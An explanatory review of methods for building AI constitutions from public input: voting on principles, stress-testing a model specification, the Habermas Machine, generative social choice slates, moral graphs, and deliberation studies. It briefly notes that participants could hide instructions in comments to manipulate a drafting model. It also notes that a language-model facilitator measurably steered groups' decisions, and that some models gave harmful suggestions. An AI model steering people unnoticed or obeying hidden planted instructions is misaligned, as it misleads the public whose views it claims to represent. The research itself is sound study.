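Another 50 people judged principles from both lists one at a time and showed no significant preference for either list's principles overall. Of the seven qualities they rated, only fairness differed significantly, with the older method's principles rated higher. People's ratings of separate principles therefore may not show which constitution they would choose.

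This is a weakness of voting on principles one by one, but it has little to do with contradictions. The older method's list is almost all advice on writing clear, detailed answers. People may have liked each item but noticed, when they saw the whole list, that it didn't cover ethics or false information.

The coherence ratings also don't show that the new constitution contains fewer conflicts. Its principles require the model to emulate any character a user specifies and also to be friendly, kind and respectful, which conflict if the user asks for a cruel villain. The older constitution has fewer principles that could conflict this way. Yet 25 people rated the new constitution as more coherent and only 9 the older one, so some of the 25 may have been expressing general approval.

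Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and gave each model 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its replies, compared with 37% for the other. The choice of principles mattered, but as in Huang and colleagues' project, the training applied one randomly chosen principle at a time, so the constitution again gave no guidance on which principle should take priority.

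### Looking for conflicts by testing models

If principles conflict mainly in use, a developer can search for the conflicts by giving models difficult cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. The researchers sampled 150,000 pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflicted. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers analysed a varied subset of 300,000.

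In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower price for fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. They scored 12 models' replies on how strongly each favoured or opposed each scenario's two values. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

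Differences between companies' models are unsurprising, since the companies have different aims. The researchers therefore looked separately at five models that OpenAI had trained to follow the same specification. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (one of the five) judged whether each reply complied with the specification. A reply failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models pass | All five fail |
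|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed. All five broke the Model Spec's rules in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. If five models try very different approaches and all of them break the rules, perhaps no approach would satisfy the rules. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. A model may be unable to follow both rules fully when a request might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' choices in such cases looked arbitrary rather than deliberate.

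A shared failure doesn't prove that the specification contradicts itself, because the five models have similar training and could share a fault. Each pair of judges also agreed only about 70% of the time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of a reply that challenged the user, because models were supposed to behave like conscientious employees under the Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the same reply as a violation, because the user had only asked the model to transform some text. The invented scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. OpenAI has since replaced the specification.

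Still, the study found thousands of apparent contradictions and ambiguities in a document that a single company wrote and carefully revised, so conflicts between principles don't arise only from combining many people's opinions. A developer could run the same test on a public constitution before adopting it, then show the public the cases in which models disagreed most.

The public could also vote on which principle should prevail in each conflict. With 75 principles there are 2,775 pairs, so collecting 1,000 votes on each would take more than 70 times as many votes as Huang and colleagues gathered. One answer per pair might not be enough, since people may put honesty above kindness in a medical diagnosis but not when a friend asks about a haircut. Majorities could also form a Condorcet cycle, putting honesty above kindness, kindness above creativity, and creativity above honesty, which would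 give the model no usable guidance on a request that involves all three.

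## Does it help to vote on whole statements or on underlying values?

In the projects described so far, people judged principles or replies one at a time. A developer could instead ask them to judge a statement that gives a complete position on the carbon tax and the reasons for it. Or it could ask only which values should guide the model.

An advantage of complete statements is that someone can check them for contradictions before anyone votes. In the carbon tax example, p is the claim that faster cuts in emissions are worth higher energy prices, q that the tax would cut emissions faster, and r that the government should introduce it. Four combinations of views on these claims are consistent. If the developer writes out each combination as a short text and holds a vote, the model gets a consistent position and a reason for it, whichever text wins.

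The check has to come before the vote, because voters may prefer a contradictory text. Suppose a fifth candidate accepts p and q but opposes the tax, and each voter prefers the text that matches her views on more of the three propositions. This contradictory text beats the package in favour of the tax by 65 votes to 35, because the two differ only on r. It beats the package that rejects only q and r by 62 to 38, and the one that rejects only p and r by 68 to 32. It also beats the package that rejects all three, by 35 to 5, with the other 60 voters indifferent. Some voters might notice the contradiction and reject the text, but it would be easy to miss in a long, well-written statement.

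### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to one another:

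1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that participants will see.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
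5. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.
6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) identifies the voting rule as Schulze's. The rule compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats every other wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule ignores the narrowest of the three victories. It is also designed so that near-identical candidates don't split the vote. This is an improvement on the distance-based rule, whose result can change when a survey asks the same question twice.

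In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. The groups preferred the system's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no critique stage. A separate panel of 155 people rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less illogical. The rating for illogicality is the closest the study comes to testing whether a statement is coherent.

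Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They also preferred statements that drew on their critiques to statements the system wrote without seeing them, so they were not just favouring the most recent statement. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the first statements gave minority views a weight of 29%, and the revised statements 36%.

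### The power to write the candidates

For the carbon tax, the outcome depends on which statements the system drafts. If all 100 voters rank the candidates by how many of the three propositions they agree with, Schulze's rule gives these results:

| Candidate statements | Winner |
|---|---|
| All four consistent packages | Faster cuts are worth the price, but the tax would not work |
| The same list without that winner | The tax would work, but faster cuts are not worth the price |
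| Only "introduce the tax" and "it would work, but is not worth the price" | Introduce the tax |

In the second row, each of the three remaining candidates beats one of the others and loses to the other. The narrowest win is 35 votes to 32, for the package that favours the tax over the package that rejects p. If we set that result aside, the package that rejects p wins, even though 68 voters accept p, the claim about energy prices. Every candidate in the table is consistent and the voters never change, so whoever drafts the candidates can make any of three positions win.

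The critique stage offers some protection, because the 33 voters whose package is missing could object and the next drafts might include it. But this works only if the drafting model takes up their objection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models on summarising public opinion, using contributions from 3,000 people on ten questions and another 4,500 people's ratings of the summaries. The models persistently underrepresented minority positions. According to the project, a summary can also depend on the order in which the model receives the contributions.

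Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They would therefore treat the output of such tools as a compass to help a public think about where to go, and they warn against using it for binding decisions. A default stance falls somewhere between these two uses. It has no legal force, but the model would repeat it to everyone who asked, and few of them would know which candidates had been on the list.

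### A slate of opposing statements

The Habermas Machine searches for one statement that everyone can endorse. Fish and colleagues instead produce a *slate*, a short list of statements that each represent a different part of the public. Their approach, which they call generative social choice, uses a language model to predict how a person would rate any statement, given her answers to a survey, and to write a statement that a given group would rate highly.

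For a slate of four statements and 100 people, each statement should represent 25 people. The procedure searches for the statement that 25 people would rate most highly, judging each statement by the lowest of its 25 highest ratings. It assigns those 25 people to the statement and repeats the search with everyone else.

If the language model did both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy a condition called *balanced justified representation*. With *n* people and *k* statements, this means that no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher while all rating their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be any that someone could write, not only those the procedure considered.

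The slate for the carbon tax must include the packages that support the tax, oppose it as useless and oppose it as too expensive, because more than 25 voters hold each of these three of the four consistent packages. The fourth statement has to cover the remaining 25 people: 10 supporters of the tax, 8 who accept only p, 2 who accept only q and the 5 who reject everything.

Each statement can be consistent, but a model that adopted the whole slate would contradict itself, because the slate is designed to show where people disagree. The slate also doesn't single out one statement for the developer to adopt, because every statement represents the same number of people. It would be more useful to a model that reports opinion, which could explain that opponents of the tax have two different objections.

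In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 Americans, generated five statements and asked a new sample of 100 to rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. When the researchers matched each statement to 20 people, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote the slate from a single prompt, the figure was 78. The procedure did only slightly better than the language model alone, although there was also a reason to expect it to represent people fairly.

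That reason weakens when the predictions are wrong. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that if predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, a group may end up with statements two levels worse than one they would all have liked, even if the drafting is perfect. No procedure that depends on such predictions can guarantee a better result. In the abortion study, predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-point scale, so some errors must have been larger.

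Boehmer and colleagues also limited the total length of the slate and divided the words in proportion to support. If nine people in ten hold an opinion, it gets 90% of the text. A developer could then adopt the viewpoint that gets the most words. For the carbon tax, this would again be the 35 supporters' package, the most common judgment set.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the Bowling Green data, it scored 3.54 out of 6 for how well statements matched people's views, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for four simpler methods. However, GPT-4o estimated these scores, and the people never saw the statements. Boehmer and colleagues warn that the language model may favour certain viewpoints and that participants could manipulate it by hiding instructions in their comments. They intend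 their work to inform political decisions at most, not to automate them.

Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard against a biased drafter. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the organisers would reject the slate if any participant's statement showed that it failed to represent a large enough group. This checks whether the slate is representative, but a developer would still have to decide which of the slate's opposing views the model should hold.

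### Asking for values instead of positions

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) hoped to get past such oppositions by asking about the values behind them. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and that matter to her for their own sake. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, checking that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value, but checking that it is open does not.

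Their method produces a *moral graph*:

1. Participants read a prompt that a user might send, such as a request for advice about an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in responding to it, and summarises the answer on a "values card". One value might be to help the person make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another might be to help her find people with more life experience to talk to.
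3. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context.
4. Each judgment becomes an arrow in the graph from the less wise value to the wiser one.

A person considers value A "wiser" than value B in some context if, once she had learned to choose by A, she would no longer need B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B better against other concerns.

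Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three prompts chosen to be divisive. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone appointing those people as experts. The researchers prefer this method to averaging, which they think would discard what people have learned and when each value applies.

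Comparing values in pairs can produce a Condorcet cycle, even if each participant is consistent. On the carbon tax, two thirds of participants might judge concern for household budgets wiser than concern for what works, a different two thirds might judge concern for what works wiser than concern for future generations, and another two thirds might judge concern for future generations wiser than concern for household budgets. Each value then loses to one of the others, so the comparisons don't identify a wisest value.

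The theory behind the graph suggests two ways to break such a circle. Participants might find that the values apply in different contexts, for example that budgets matter most when a user is struggling with bills and future generations matter most when she is writing a climate plan. Or someone might propose a fourth value that shows how to balance the other three. Klingefjord and colleagues believe this extra information could overcome some of the impasses in social choice theory, but they leave a full account beyond the scope of their paper. Both remedies could fail, and the developer would then need a tie-breaking rule. One such rule is to ignore the narrowest majority, but it wouldn't help in this example because all three majorities are the same size.

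Even a graph without cycles would not keep the model's positions consistent. Values guide attention but can't establish facts, such as whether the tax would cut emissions. The wisest value can also change with the context. When asked whether faster cuts are worth higher energy prices, the model might focus on families who can't pay their bills and answer no. When asked about the carbon tax, it might focus on future generations and answer yes. It would then reject p but accept r, which no voter in the example does. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare the model's positions across contexts.

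The moral graph may be better suited to guiding how a model talks to people than which side it takes. A value such as helping someone make her own choice favours a reply that takes no stance. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), including the moral graph's three creators, argue that preference rankings fail to record why people hold their preferences. A model given only the fact that 65 voters oppose a tax also lacks their reasons. But the paper describes structured approaches like its own as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

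### Separate statements and vague ones

Checking each statement before the vote prevents contradictions within statements but not between them. Suppose a developer uses the Habermas Machine three times, for statements on taxes, public spending and borrowing. As in the earlier budget example, a different two-thirds of voters could support each of lower taxes, no spending cuts and no new borrowing. Each statement might be well argued and internally consistent, but the government could not follow all three. The impossibility theorems still apply when people vote on whole statements, because each statement counts as a long proposition.

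If the developer asked for one statement on all three subjects, the statement would keep growing, because spending is linked to pensions and health care, and carbon taxes to petrol and home heating. As it grew, it would become harder for voters to read and for the developer to check. With hundreds of linked issues, few people would agree with any complete statement, and the drafter's choice of candidate statements would matter even more.

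Statements are easier to keep short and popular if they are vague. Almost everyone in the carbon tax example might agree that the country should cut emissions in ways that work and that families can afford. Supporters of the tax could take this as an argument for it, while the 33 voters who think the tax would not work and the 27 who think it costs too much could take it as an argument against. A checker would find no contradiction in the statement, but a model trained on it would have to decide for itself what it implies about the tax.

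Fish and colleagues encountered this problem in early tests of their system, when GPT-4o sometimes wrote that abortion was a sensitive and controversial topic, without taking a position. They added a filter for such statements, but it had nothing to remove in the final study. They also required each statement to express an entire viewpoint, because they expected statements covering only part of a viewpoint to be vague and inoffensive.

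Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, criticizes this kind of agreement more broadly. She mainly studied Polis, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, and its developers' experiments with language models. She argues that generic, widely acceptable statements can create "illusions of consensus". The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group stopped using Polis after one trial because they found "no substantive connections" between the statements it presented as a consensus. A developer who wants connected positions would have the same complaint, since statements that are each popular don't necessarily form a coherent view.

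In reply to a related worry, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, since people may endorse one because it describes their disagreement fairly. Describing disagreement fairly is a reasonable goal for a mediator, but it makes endorsements hard to turn into default stances. If all 100 voters endorse a fair summary of the carbon tax debate, the developer has learned how the model should describe the debate but not which side it should take.

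### Does discussion bring majorities into line?

If people discussed the carbon tax before voting, their views might change enough to remove the contradiction. Agreement about whether the tax would work would be enough, because it would then get either 68 votes or none. The contradiction would also have to disappear if the average majority on the three propositions, now 65%, grew beyond two thirds. No consistent voter accepts all of p, q and not-r, so support for those three can't average more than two thirds.

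Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. For the three carbon tax propositions, that gap averages 30 points. Using the Habermas Machine increased agreement within groups by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous on a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. If agreement among the whole public rose by eight points on all three propositions, the average gap would be 38 points. That is more than the 33 points that correspond to two-thirds support, so the public's majorities could no longer contradict one another.

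However, these gains occurred inside groups of about five, and different groups can settle on opposite positions. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. They found some evidence of a shared shift on five of them, but views on Brexit did not change. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, a large change that still produced only a narrow majority. Narrow majorities are the most likely to contradict majority views on other issues.

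Growing agreement can even create a contradiction between majority positions. Suppose three people in a group of five accept p, q and the tax, and the other two reject all three. The majorities are consistent, and the gap between majority and minority is 20 points on each proposition. After a discussion in which each side learns from the other, two supporters decide that the tax would not work, so they reject p and oppose the tax. Both opponents now accept p but still reject q, because they think faster cuts are not worth the price. Majorities of three to two now accept p and q, but four of the five oppose the tax. The majority positions contradict one another, even though the average gap has risen from 20 points to 33.

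The study measured agreement one question at a time, so it cannot distinguish this outcome from a helpful one. Other evidence is indirect. Deliberative Polls have moved people's rankings of policy options towards a common left-right order. If views on premises and conclusions also lined up this way (unidimensional alignment), majorities would be consistent. But in simulations by Kopecky and Betz, highly polarised groups had consistent majorities more often than moderately polarised ones, so a discussion that breaks up two opposing camps might make inconsistent majorities more likely.

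The Habermas Machine is also poorly suited to producing agreement about facts. It doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. If most participants start with a false belief about what a carbon tax would do, the group statement may repeat it.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be structured around reaching consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target, training data and aggregation method each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. A system that rewards endorsement won't necessarily bring out the disagreement about q that the carbon tax voters would need to resolve.

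More recent experiments also cast doubt on how reliably AI brings groups together. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people used live text chats to discuss how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. A language model facilitator did not significantly improve consensus in either study. Participants still preferred having it, mostly because they found it inclusive, although participation was no more equal than without it. The facilitator also measurably steered the groups' decisions. These results don't refute the earlier ones, because live chat differs from the private exchanges of the Habermas Machine. But a developer could not rely on participants to notice if the facilitator influenced their positions.
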